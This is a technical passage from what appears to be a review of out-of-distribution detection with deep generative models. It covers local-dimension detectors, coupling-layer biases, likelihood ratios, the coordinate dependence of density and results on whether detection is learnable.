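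The size of the effect is harder to explain. In the 2018 experiment, house numbers had about 10^994 times the density of photographs. If fewer than one in a million samples are house numbers and σ/ε is 50, the formula requires a gap of about 590 dimensions. Pope and colleagues' highest estimates, 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 19 for SVHN, differ by only seven, which would give a factor below 10^12. The explanation therefore works only if the dimensions differ much more at the scale of a few grey levels. This is plausible, since Guth and colleagues found differences of that order between ImageNet photographs.

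The likelihoods alone can't show that the region is low-dimensional. A region 50 times narrower in 590 of the 3,072 directions has roughly the same volume as one 2.1 times narrower in all of them, and the second would involve no drop in dimension.

### Evidence for thin regions

If images of house numbers occupy a thin layer, a small push in a random direction should move them out of it. Kim and Yoon added random noise to SVHN house numbers and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two and a half grey levels, barely changes how a picture looks, but it brought the AUROC close to 1 for both models. However, they compared noisy house numbers with clean images like those the models were trained on, and noise should lower the likelihood of those images too. The experiment therefore shows that the high-density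 region around house numbers is thin, but not that it is thinner than the region around photographs.

*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched directly for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density. One of the models generates 256 by 256 pictures of faces, a higher resolution than most experiments on the paradox use. The search found cartoons and blurry images with much higher densities than ordinary samples, although the training data contained no cartoons. These models therefore have high-density regions that sampling almost never reaches.

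### Measuring the dimension around one image

A detector based on this idea needs the local dimension at a single unfamiliar image. If that image shows a house number, for example, neighbouring data points can't provide an estimate, because the training set contains no house numbers and the model doesn't generate any. Kamkari and colleagues instead extract the dimension from the trained model.

With a flow, they examine the function that turns noise z into an image. Its Jacobian has d singular values, s₁ to s_d, which measure how far the image moves when the noise changes slightly in each of d perpendicular directions. A value near zero marks a direction in which the model allows almost no variation. The estimated dimension is the number of singular values above a cut-off τ. The same numbers determine the likelihood:

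ln p(x) = ln p_Z(z) − Σ ln s_i

Ten singular values of 10^−4 raise the density by a factor of 10^40. If τ is larger than 10^−4, they also lower the dimension count by ten, so a high density caused by strong squeezing comes with a lower dimension count.

With a diffusion model, the estimator makes many slightly noisy copies of the image and computes the gradient of the log density at each. Close to the surface of plausible images, these gradients point straight back towards it. Together they span the directions perpendicular to the surface, so their rank, the number of independent directions among them, estimates d − m. In practice, the estimator again finds the rank by counting the singular values above a cut-off.

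No single cut-off worked well for every data set. Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimated the average dimension of the training images with local principal component analysis, which counts the main directions of variation among an image's neighbours. They then adjusted τ until the model's average for 80 training images matched this estimate. The adjustment uses no OOD data. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, it gave an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.730 and 0.737 for two fixed cut-offs.

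### Two thresholds

The detector accepts an image only if its likelihood and its local dimension both exceed their thresholds. A low likelihood marks the image as OOD, as in Bishop's rule. A high likelihood with a low dimension also marks it as OOD, because the image probably lies in a thin region that has high density but contains little probability mass. The table compares the AUROC of likelihood alone with that of both thresholds together.

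| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
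| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The second threshold nearly solves the problem of telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers (SVHN) for both kinds of model. It helps much less with celebrity faces (CelebA) and hardly at all with CIFAR-100, whose pictures are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10. Serrà and colleagues' file-size correction, applied to the same flow, scored 0.835 on SVHN and 0.479 on CelebA. It also lowered the score for a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 from 0.987 to 0.771, while the two thresholds do not lower that score.

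Part of that advantage comes from how Kamkari and colleagues calculated the AUROC. Two thresholds do not give a single ranking of images, so the researchers tried about 500,000 pairs of thresholds and kept the best detection rate for each false-alarm rate. A developer without OOD examples cannot know which pairs are best. With this method, adding a second threshold can also hardly lower the score, because one can set it so low that it rejects nothing.

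Replacing local dimension with the length of the log-density gradient gave only 0.722 on SVHN with the flow, so an arbitrary second measurement is not enough. But in the four pairs for which Kamkari and colleagues tested local dimension alone, combining it with likelihood never beat the better of the two used separately. The flow's local dimension alone scored 0.936 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With the datasets swapped it scored 0.014, and the combined result came entirely from the likelihood.

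Local dimension may add little to the likelihood in the main example. If high likelihood were treated as the warning sign, the flow's AUROC on SVHN would be 1 − 0.063 = 0.937, almost the same as with local dimension. Reversing the likelihood would do worse than the two thresholds for the flow trained on CelebA (0.854 against 0.949) but better for the diffusion model (0.913 against 0.747). The results agree with the geometric explanation, but a dimension estimate that simply fell as the likelihood rose would produce much of the same improvement.

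### The model's own samples

Some of these failures could occur because the model fits real photographs poorly. Kamkari and colleagues removed this possibility by using the model's own samples as the familiar images, since those samples come by definition from the regions where the model places its probability.

Likelihood did even worse when samples from the CIFAR-10 flow were the familiar images and SVHN images were the unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of 0.014. With the diffusion model it was 0.000, so virtually every generated picture had a lower likelihood than virtually every house number. The two thresholds raised these figures to 0.950 and 0.987. These comparisons are the clearest evidence that density and probability differ, because they do not depend on how well the model fits CIFAR-10. More accurate calculations of the diffusion model's likelihoods still gave house numbers higher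 values than real CIFAR-10 images, so numerical error is an unlikely cause.

The same check produced a result that the simple geometric account did not predict. A flow trained on MNIST separates real digits from FashionMNIST perfectly by likelihood, as expected, because clothing is more complex. But it gives its own generated digits lower likelihoods than clothing, with an AUROC of 0.007. Using the two thresholds raises the AUROC to 0.999, so the generated digits do have higher estimated dimensions. Kamkari and colleagues consider it an open question why diffusion models give their own samples such low likelihoods.

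### Where the explanation is incomplete

The experiments used images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels, and the diffusion estimator needs a great deal of computation for larger ones. The recommended number of noisy copies is four times the number of dimensions, so one 512 by 512 RGB image would require about 3.1 million evaluations of the network, followed by an analysis of a very large matrix.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) presented a faster estimator, FLIPD, in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*. It measures how quickly the density at an image changes as noise blurs the distribution. If the noise has standard deviation s, the log density is approximately (m − d) × ln s plus a constant, because the noise spreads the probability across the d − m thin directions. If doubling s divides the density by 2^3,000 in a space of 3,072 dimensions, then m is 72. They applied FLIPD to images with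 about a million pixel values by working in the compressed representation used by the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Different estimators give different dimensions for the same image. Kamkari and colleagues found that their diffusion estimates differed greatly from those of established methods, and FLIPD's results for photographs depend on the network's design. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) adds that the original proof behind FLIPD covered only flat surfaces, an assumption the paper calls "highly unrealistic". A detector can still work if the estimates rank images correctly. But FLIPD's rankings also correlate with compressed file size, which makes it hard to separate an explanation based on dimension from one based on complexity or entropy.

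A low dimension does not always mean a low probability. Some of the ImageNet photographs in Guth and colleagues' study had a high density and a low dimension but were still a normal part of the data. The two-threshold rule does not multiply density by volume, so it may reject these photographs along with the images of house numbers. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) avoids estimating dimension. A flow preserves a region's probability when it maps the region to noise, so images from an improbable region should become noise that is untypical of a Gaussian. The detector tests for such noise.

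Kamkari and colleagues also assume that no image belongs to both the familiar and the unfamiliar set. This seems reasonable for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and it means that the true CIFAR-10 density on house numbers is practically zero. The spike is then an error in the model, confined to a region with very little probability. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's entropy argument works without such an error but requires the two distributions to overlap. Inspecting the images cannot settle which description is right, because neither set has a known boundary.

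The largest gap is that the geometry explains how a model could have a density spike on house numbers, but not why the spike would be there. Pixel space contains countless other thin surfaces, and a model could in principle have its spikes on any of them. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that a match between the spikes and a particular OOD data set might look like "an unbelievable coincidence", and they turn to research on the biases of image models to explain it. Lu and colleagues found that even a Glow trained on a single complex photograph ranked simple images highest, so the location of the spikes probably depends more on the model than on its training data.

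## The view that the models learn texture rather than content

An image's likelihood depends almost entirely on its exact pixel values and very little on what it shows. The 2018 Glow model needs about 10,600 bits to encode an average CIFAR-10 test image. Adding the image's class, one of ten, as an input to a perfect model would save at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, on average. Content includes more than the class, but a model can achieve most of its likelihood by predicting pixels from nearby pixels. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that their models captured low-level statistics of this kind. If so, house numbers would get high likelihoods because their pixels are easy to predict.

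Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute the failure to inductive bias, the tendency of a model's design and training procedure to favour some solutions over others. They prove that the training objective alone cannot prevent the failure. For any model with bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, another density exists that matches the model on every training image and is as high as one likes on the unfamiliar ones. Their construction keeps the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images and moves the remaining probability to tiny balls around the unfamiliar ones. This density is artificial because it is zero on held-out photographs, which any test set would reveal. The proof therefore doesn't show how real flows behave, so Kirichenko and colleagues examined the flows' layers.

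### How a coupling layer predicts pixels

Glow and an earlier flow, RealNVP, are built mainly from coupling layers. Each layer divides the values it receives into two groups. It leaves the first group, x_keep, unchanged, and a neural network uses that group to compute a shift t and a log-scale s for the second:

y_change = (x_change + t(x_keep)) × exp(s(x_keep))

The layer is easy to invert because x_keep is still available afterwards. It adds the sum of the s values to the stretching term of the log-likelihood, so training favours a large s. But a large s also enlarges the output, which pushes the noise pattern z away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers the other term. This penalty is avoided only if x_change + t is already close to zero, which means −t must predict x_change well. An image therefore has a high likelihood when the layers can predict its hidden pixels accurately.

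Suppose a layer hides half of a 32 by 32 colour image, or 1,536 values, and predicts them with a typical error of two grey levels on a smooth image and eight on a textured one. It can stretch the smaller errors four times as much, which gives the smooth image two more bits per hidden value, or 3,072 bits in total. In the 2018 experiment, house numbers scored about 3,300 bits higher than CIFAR-10 photographs, so a modest difference in predictability could account for the gap.

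RealNVP usually hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel is surrounded by visible ones. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values in any smooth picture, so a network that learns to predict from neighbours on one dataset can do so on another. Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the predictions of a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST and found that it filled in handwritten digits well, although its training data contained none. The first layers of a flow trained on ImageNet did the same for celebrity faces. The scale s was especially large in plain backgrounds and big patches of one colour.

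Hiding half of the image instead of alternate pixels revealed a second mechanism. The first layer predicted the bottom half from the top half poorly, but the next two layers reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. The network was trained only on clothing, so it could not have inferred the top of a digit from the bottom alone. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in its changes to the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling-layer co-adaptation. It works on images unlike the training data, as does prediction from neighbouring pixels.

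### Edges in the noise

A flow's noise pattern z has as many entries as the image, so it can be displayed as a picture. When Kirichenko and colleagues passed digits through a flow trained on FashionMNIST, the edges of the digits were visible in z. The edges became clearer when the researchers averaged z over 40 copies of the image, each with different small random noise. In the noise patterns of a flow trained on CelebA, house numbers were recognisable and some edges of the CelebA faces were visible. These flows encode what a picture looks like at each position more than what it depicts.

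These pictures suggest why the flow does not generate digits. Generation starts from independent random noise, which almost never contains the outline of a digit.

But the CelebA flow had learned some content. Kirichenko and colleagues took the noise patterns of several images, replaced the part corresponding to a 10 by 10 square in the centre with fresh noise, and ran the flow backwards. The surroundings barely changed, but the flow added a face in the middle, even when the original image was a house number. So a model may have learned what faces look like without this having much effect on its likelihoods.

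### Changing the design

If the design of the flow causes the failure, a different design should change the ranking of the same datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three RealNVP flows of equal size with different masking patterns. With the checkerboard pattern, the unfamiliar datasets had higher likelihoods than the training datasets. Masking half of the image reduced but did not eliminate the problem. The third pattern divided the image into quadrants and predicted each from the previous one, which made both mechanisms harder to use. It gave FashionMNIST a higher average likelihood than MNIST, but CelebA still scored slightly below SVHN.

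"Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data" also adds a bottleneck of 10, 50 or 100 numbers to the networks inside the coupling layers. In flows trained on FashionMNIST, this lowered the likelihood of MNIST below that of FashionMNIST, which stayed about the same. In flows trained on CelebA, the bottleneck helped, but SVHN images still received slightly higher likelihoods than CelebA images.

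In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) replaced Glow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the whole image and so favour local patterns, whereas fully connected layers have no built-in preference for nearby pixels. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the change raised the AUROC from 0.15 to 0.81. It also made Glow a much worse density model, with 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, because images do contain local correlations and the fully connected version used them less well.

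The noise distribution also affects the likelihoods. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) trained Glow on only the trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST. When they replaced the single Gaussian with two peaks, one for each class, the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680. However, models with a single Gaussian gave digits high likelihoods even when trained on just one of the classes, so a mismatch in the number of peaks does not fully explain the high likelihoods.

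Kirichenko and colleagues also kept the RealNVP flow but trained it on features instead of pixels. EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, produced 1,792 features for each image. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.060 on pixels to 0.733 on features, and for CelebA against SVHN it rose from 0.063 to above 0.999. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the 3,072 pixel values, so high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. The comparison does not isolate the flow's bias, though, because EfficientNet was trained on a large labelled dataset that was not used to train the pixel flows.

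Flows can also separate these datasets in pixel space when trained to. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images and lower that of SVHN images, and it separated the two clearly. But it gave images from CelebA, which it was not trained on, likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10.

### Local features that all photographs share

Schirrmeister and colleagues tested how much of the likelihood comes from local features. They subtracted from each pixel the average of the 3 by 3 block around it and estimated how common each difference was. They then added up the log probabilities of these differences to get a crude score for each image. This score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with the likelihoods from full Glow models. Likelihoods from small Glow models that processed only 8 by 8 patches correlated more strongly with those of the full models, at above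 0.95.

They then trained full Glow models separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small pictures. The rank correlation between the likelihoods from any two of these models was above 0.96. A flow trained only on house numbers therefore ranks images in nearly the same order as one trained only on animals and vehicles, which is consistent with the 2018 figures.

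Another experiment separated texture from visible content. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result looked much more like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the other image.

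Glow models contain information about an image's content, but fine detail can obscure it in the total likelihood. Glow handles fine and coarse structure at different stages. In a version with three scales, the first two each set aside part of the noise pattern and passed the rest on. Exchanging the last part between a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image, then running the flow backwards, also exchanged the objects in the pictures. The last scale's likelihood contributions had an average correlation of only 0.26 between models trained on different datasets, but the first two scales, which handle finer detail, dominated the total. Using the last scale alone raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.929.

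### Dividing out the background

If local statistics dominate the likelihood, a second model that captures only those statistics could cancel their effect. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea for DNA. Their model of known bacteria detected DNA from newly discovered classes with an AUROC of only 0.626, because its likelihoods depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C. They found a similar problem in FashionMNIST, where the likelihood correlated with the proportion of black pixels at 0.85.

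They treat an input as a background part x_B and a content part x_S, generated independently, so that

log p(x) = log p(x_B) + log p(x_S)

A background model p₀ has the same architecture but trains on corrupted data, in which random values, usually 10 to 20 percent of them, have been replaced. The corruption should destroy shapes but preserve general statistics. If both models describe the background equally well, its terms cancel:

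log p(x) − log p₀(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)

A low ratio marks the input as OOD. With PixelCNN++, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. On the DNA data, the AUROC rose to 0.755. Ren and colleagues used some OOD examples to choose the corruption rate, but these didn't come from the datasets in the final test.

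Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the corrupted data with Tiny Images to get a general model of small pictures. The table shows AUROC values for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images scored | Full likelihood | Last scale only | Ratio to general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.929 | 0.939 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.600 | 0.668 |

Both corrections work far better on house numbers (SVHN) than on CIFAR-100, whose images differ from CIFAR-10 mainly in content. Removing texture from the score therefore doesn't make what remains a good measure of content. When a correction divides one model's likelihood by another's, the two models must also share biases. Schirrmeister and colleagues divided Glow's likelihood by that of a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images, and the AUROC on SVHN was only 0.166.

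The ratio method with corrupted data did poorly on other models and dataset pairs. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied it to VAEs and obtained 0.617 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, compared with 0.557 for likelihood alone. It made almost no difference for SVHN against CIFAR-10 (0.570, compared with 0.574) or for clothing classes left out of training (0.560, compared with 0.565). Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, also found that many corrected likelihood scores fail on VAEs.

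*Resultant* (2024) explains why the ratio need not help. It changes the gap between the average familiar and unfamiliar scores by

average of log p₀ over OOD images − average of log p₀ over familiar images

The gap widens only if the background model gives unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones, as it should for house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 model. With the datasets swapped, the gap should shrink, but detection can still improve if the scores also become less spread out. Using the Tiny Images model raised detection on the swapped datasets from 0.983 to 1.000. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the problem as not fully solved, because the developer has to discover which background statistics to cancel and train a model of them.

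### Typical sets or a faulty model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that models trained on CIFAR-10 assign high density to images of house numbers only because the models are wrong. They think the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, so a perfect model could detect every house number by likelihood alone.

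They understand the typical-set explanation to require that house numbers be possible but very rare under the true distribution. In that case, no detector could be perfect, and a wrong model could do better than the right one. They demonstrated the second point by treating a trained Glow as the true distribution and fitting another Glow to 40,000 of its samples. The second Glow was less accurate (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected celebrity faces slightly better (AUROC 0.98 against 0.96).

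They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. In a long sequence of random binary digits that are each 1 with probability 75 percent, the most probable sequence is all ones, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 percent ones. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. The typical set's high probability and small size are therefore no reason to exclude the all-ones sequence.

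The objection about overlap is weaker than it looks. If the CIFAR-10 distribution produced a house number once in 10^100 images, perfect detection would be impossible, but the unavoidable error would be far too small to matter. Zhang and colleagues also concede that nobody can test whether the two distributions overlap. Wang and colleagues deny that failed detection shows the model is wrong, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem can explain much of the reversal by differences in entropy.

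The argument about model error holds even if one accepts typical sets. Like the geometric account, it relies on the fact that a small set of images needs very little total probability for each image in it to be highly likely. If the true distribution contains a million equally likely photographs, a model needs to move only 0.01 percent of their probability to make 100 house numbers as likely as any photograph. A model can therefore produce excellent samples and achieve excellent held-out likelihoods but still fail as a detector.

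Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the combination of architecture and maximum-likelihood training. This training penalises a model heavily for giving real data too little density, but hardly at all for spreading some density elsewhere. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting bell curve peaks at zero, although values near zero are very rare in the data. Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ with an added penalty on the density of OOD images. The likelihoods of familiar images remained high, so the architecture allows better solutions than ordinary training produces.

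### Random errors and shared errors

A single model could be wrong by chance, but in 2018 neither averaging five flows nor stopping training early would have removed the reversal. If the high densities are errors, the models share them, as expected when they have the same architecture and training objective.

Some of the error varies between models. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato trained collections of VAEs and scored each image by how much its likelihood varied across the models. This gave an AUROC of 0.921 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, compared with 0.557 for likelihood. Models can therefore all assign high likelihoods to unfamiliar images, even though the exact values for each image differ between models.

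Wang and colleagues' single Gaussian showed the same reversal, so the bias is not confined to neural networks. This supports the view that simple pixel statistics are enough to cause it, but weakens the claim that coupling layers or convolutions specifically are the cause.

### Where the model errs and what it costs

Kamkari and colleagues' geometric account does not explain why a flow's density would spike on house numbers rather than on some other thin surface. The coupling layers may explain this. When a layer predicts a hidden value accurately, it can multiply the small remaining error by a large factor. During generation, the flow runs backwards and divides by that factor, so the value can hardly vary once its neighbours are fixed. Around an image with many predictable pixels, there are therefore many directions in which the flow's samples barely vary, which gives the image both a high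 density and a low estimated dimension.

The flow's inductive bias creates spikes of high density at smooth images because what the flow learned from photographs also applies to them. The spikes persist because they occupy so little volume that they hold too little probability for training to remove them.

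## The view that density is the wrong test even when known exactly

Le Lan and Dinh show that a threshold on density can flag the wrong inputs even if the developer knows the true density of the data exactly, because an input's density depends on the coordinates that describe it. A perfect density model could therefore be a poor detector, even if the high densities on house numbers are only model errors. This contradicts *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, which describes density estimation as, in theory, the best possible method of OOD detection.

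### Changing the coordinates

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone encrypts the file, so a perfect classifier for encrypted files should return the same label. Le Lan and Dinh hold anomaly detectors to the same standard. They argue that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's result should not change under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates f, because such a change loses no information and leaves the probability of every set of inputs unchanged.

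Density does change. If z = f(x), then

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

This is the formula behind a flow's likelihood, rearranged, so density falls wherever f stretches space.

The consequences appear even in one dimension. Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1, with 95 percent of the probability spread evenly over the lower half and 5 percent over the upper half. A threshold that accepts the densest 95 percent rejects the upper half. The table describes the same measurements in two other coordinates, u and w. For x up to 0.5, u = 1.9x and w = 3.8x. For larger x, u = 0.95 + 0.1(x − 0.5) and w = 1.9 + 0.02(x − 0.5).

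| Coordinate | Range of the common values | Their density | Range of the rare values | Their density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 to 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 |
| u | 0 to 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 1 |
| w | 0 to 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 to 1.91 | 5 |

In u, every value has the same density, so a density threshold cannot separate rare values from common ones. In w, the rare values have ten times the density of the common ones, so the same threshold rule would accept all the rare values and reject some common ones.

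Both tricks work in any number of dimensions. To make the density uniform, Le Lan and Dinh replace each coordinate in turn with the probability of a smaller value, given the coordinates before it. Every input then has a density of 1, so a typicality test accepts everything too. To impose an arbitrary ranking, they pick any continuous positive score s(x) that stays above some minimum, leave the first d − 1 coordinates alone and replace the last with

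z_d = ∫ p(x₁, …, x_{d−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{d−1}, t) dt, from t = 0 to x_d

Suppose a change of coordinates stretches space by p/s at each point, where p is the original density there and s is the density we want. The new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. For images, re-mapping one colour value of one pixel is enough to give every image any density we choose.

Fixing the overall distribution in advance doesn't help. A flow, for example, is trained to map the data to standard Gaussian noise. Le Lan and Dinh show that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can still swap the densities of any two points without altering the distribution. It first makes the density uniform, then rotates a small region containing both points by half a turn, with the rotation decreasing to zero at the region's edge, and finally reverses the first step.

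None of this depends on high dimension, so dimension cannot be the whole explanation for the failure of density scores.

### Whether pixel values are special

One objection is that nobody stores photographs in coordinates designed to defeat a detector, and many ordinary changes of coordinates don't change how images rank by density. Converting red, green and blue into brightness and colour differences, or taking a Fourier transform, stretches space equally everywhere, so it multiplies every density by the same constant. The argument therefore matters in practice only if natural, non-linear changes reorder images.

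Changing how pixel values are encoded can greatly change how the densities of two images compare. Digital cameras generally measure light on a linear scale and then apply a curve that gives dark tones more of the available levels. A common approximation is pixel value = intensity^(1/2.2), with both scaled from 0 to 1. Converting back to linear light multiplies the density at a dark value of 31 (out of 255) by 5.7 and roughly halves it at a bright value of 230. These factors multiply across dimensions, so the density ratio between a 512 by 512 pixel color image with every value at 31 and one with every value at 230 changes by a factor of about 10^821,000, or 3.5 bits per dimension. By comparison, the 2018 density gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs was 1.075 bits per dimension.

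In the 2018 experiments, for example, Glow's Gaussian term, which is the density of the noise pattern z, ranked the two datasets correctly. Adding the stretching term converts that density to pixel coordinates and reverses the ranking, even though the model and the images are the same.

One argument for using pixel values is that the camera's curve roughly follows the sensitivity of the human eye, so equal steps in pixel value look more nearly equal than equal steps in light intensity. This is a good reason to prefer pixel values for comparing two shades of grey, but a much weaker reason to trust volumes in the space of whole images, where shifting a texture by a few pixels can move a picture farther than replacing its subject. This defence of density also depends on an unstated assumption about what people notice, and Le Lan and Dinh want developers to state such assumptions.

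They also give an example in ordinary pixel coordinates, using 15,625 coloured pixels, nearly all of them random shades of black. About one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much volume in colour space as the white ones, so black and white have equal density. A density threshold accepts the white pixels and rejects the dark grey ones, which a viewer can hardly tell from black. This is weaker evidence against density than it seems, because the dark grey pixels are the rarest. The threshold is wrong only if "anomaly" means something that stands out to the eye.

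A more serious limitation is that digital images are discrete, so each possible image has a probability, not just a density, and relabelling the images doesn't change it. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their constructions don't carry over directly, but argue that the choice of categories has a similar effect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with training data containing 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of breeds gives a typical dog one-hundredth the probability of a typical cat, although both are familiar. A developer who wants to detect other animals should model species rather than breeds.

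### Ratios of two densities

An invertible change of coordinates leaves the ratio of two densities unchanged, because both are divided by the same stretching factor, which cancels. Suppose the unfamiliar measurements in the earlier example are spread evenly over x. Their density divided by the familiar density is 0.53 in the lower half and 10 in the upper half. In w, the unfamiliar densities become 0.26 and 50, but the ratios are still 0.53 and 10.

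Density is also a ratio, of probability to volume. As Bishop pointed out, his rule amounts to comparing the training density p_in with a uniform density over pixel space. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) therefore treats the ratio of two densities as the proper test and density as a special case. It relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If unfamiliar inputs come from a known density p_out, a threshold on p_out(x)/p_in(x) catches the most of them of any test with the same false-alarm rate.

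The best test depends heavily on p_out, which is usually unknown. In the table, familiar values follow a standard Gaussian, whose density the detector knows exactly. The narrow Gaussian is Zhang and Wischik's example, and the one centred on 2 comes from Li and colleagues.

| Unfamiliar values | Best sign of unfamiliarity | AUROC of the best score | AUROC of low density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 2, spread 1 | Large x | 0.921 | 0.855 |
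| Centred on −2, spread 1 | Small x | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| Equal mixture of those two | Distance from 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Centred on 0, spread 0.1 | Closeness to 0 | 0.937 | 0.063 |

The last row reproduces the CIFAR-10 and SVHN failure in one dimension with no model error. Low density is the best test only for the mixture. For detecting values centred on 2, a deliberately wrong model does better than the true one. Li and colleagues move the centre of the model's Gaussian towards minus infinity, and its ranking approaches the best possible even though it fits the familiar data very badly.

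Choosing the second density therefore means deciding what counts as different. Serrà and colleagues in effect chose the distribution that a file compressor implies, and Ren and colleagues chose a model of corrupted training images. If the second density is a general model of small photographs, a CIFAR-10 detector tests for whatever distinguishes CIFAR-10 from photographs in general. Zhang and Wischik suggest defining the "semantics" of the training data as the features that the second distribution lacks, but the developer still has to choose that distribution.

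### When no algorithm can succeed

Zhang and colleagues proved that no detector can guarantee better performance than random chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. Some assumption is necessary because the unfamiliar data might consist entirely of inputs that a given detector accepts, whatever rule it follows.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined which assumptions would be enough to make detection learnable. They consider a collection of possible pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar distribution. Detection is learnable for the collection if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest error its class of models allows on every pair, at a rate that does not depend on the pair. The algorithm is not given the share α of future inputs that will be unfamiliar.

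When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, it is impossible under broad conditions to learn from familiar data alone a detector that is best for every mix of the two. Suppose that 10 percent of familiar inputs and 10 percent of unfamiliar ones fall in the same region and look identical there. If α is the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar, accepting that region adds 0.1α to the error rate, and rejecting it adds 0.1(1 − α). Accepting is better only when α is below one half, and familiar training data contain no information about α, however much is collected.

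*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on α. The Gaussian table shows how this happens. The best score for detecting values centred on 2 has an AUROC of only 0.079 against values centred on −2. No single score can average more than 0.855 over the two, although a score chosen for either one alone can reach 0.921.

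Separating the two distributions does not guarantee that detection is learnable either. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable for all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, so an algorithm could eventually succeed by memorising every familiar image and rejecting the rest, but pixel space contains far too many images for this to be practical. Fang and colleagues' results are more encouraging for far-OOD data, which they define as data separated from the familiar data by a minimum distance. They consider the theory of near-OOD detection an open question, because pairs such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may overlap.

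### Conditions that make learning possible

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the necessary number of training examples depend on the distribution. Even under this definition, detection is not always learnable when the in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap. In the paper's counterexample, each possible detector rejects a single number between 0 and 1. A training sample rules out only the numbers it contains, which leaves infinitely many candidates for the rejected number. The counterexample disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists within a sufficiently simple class.

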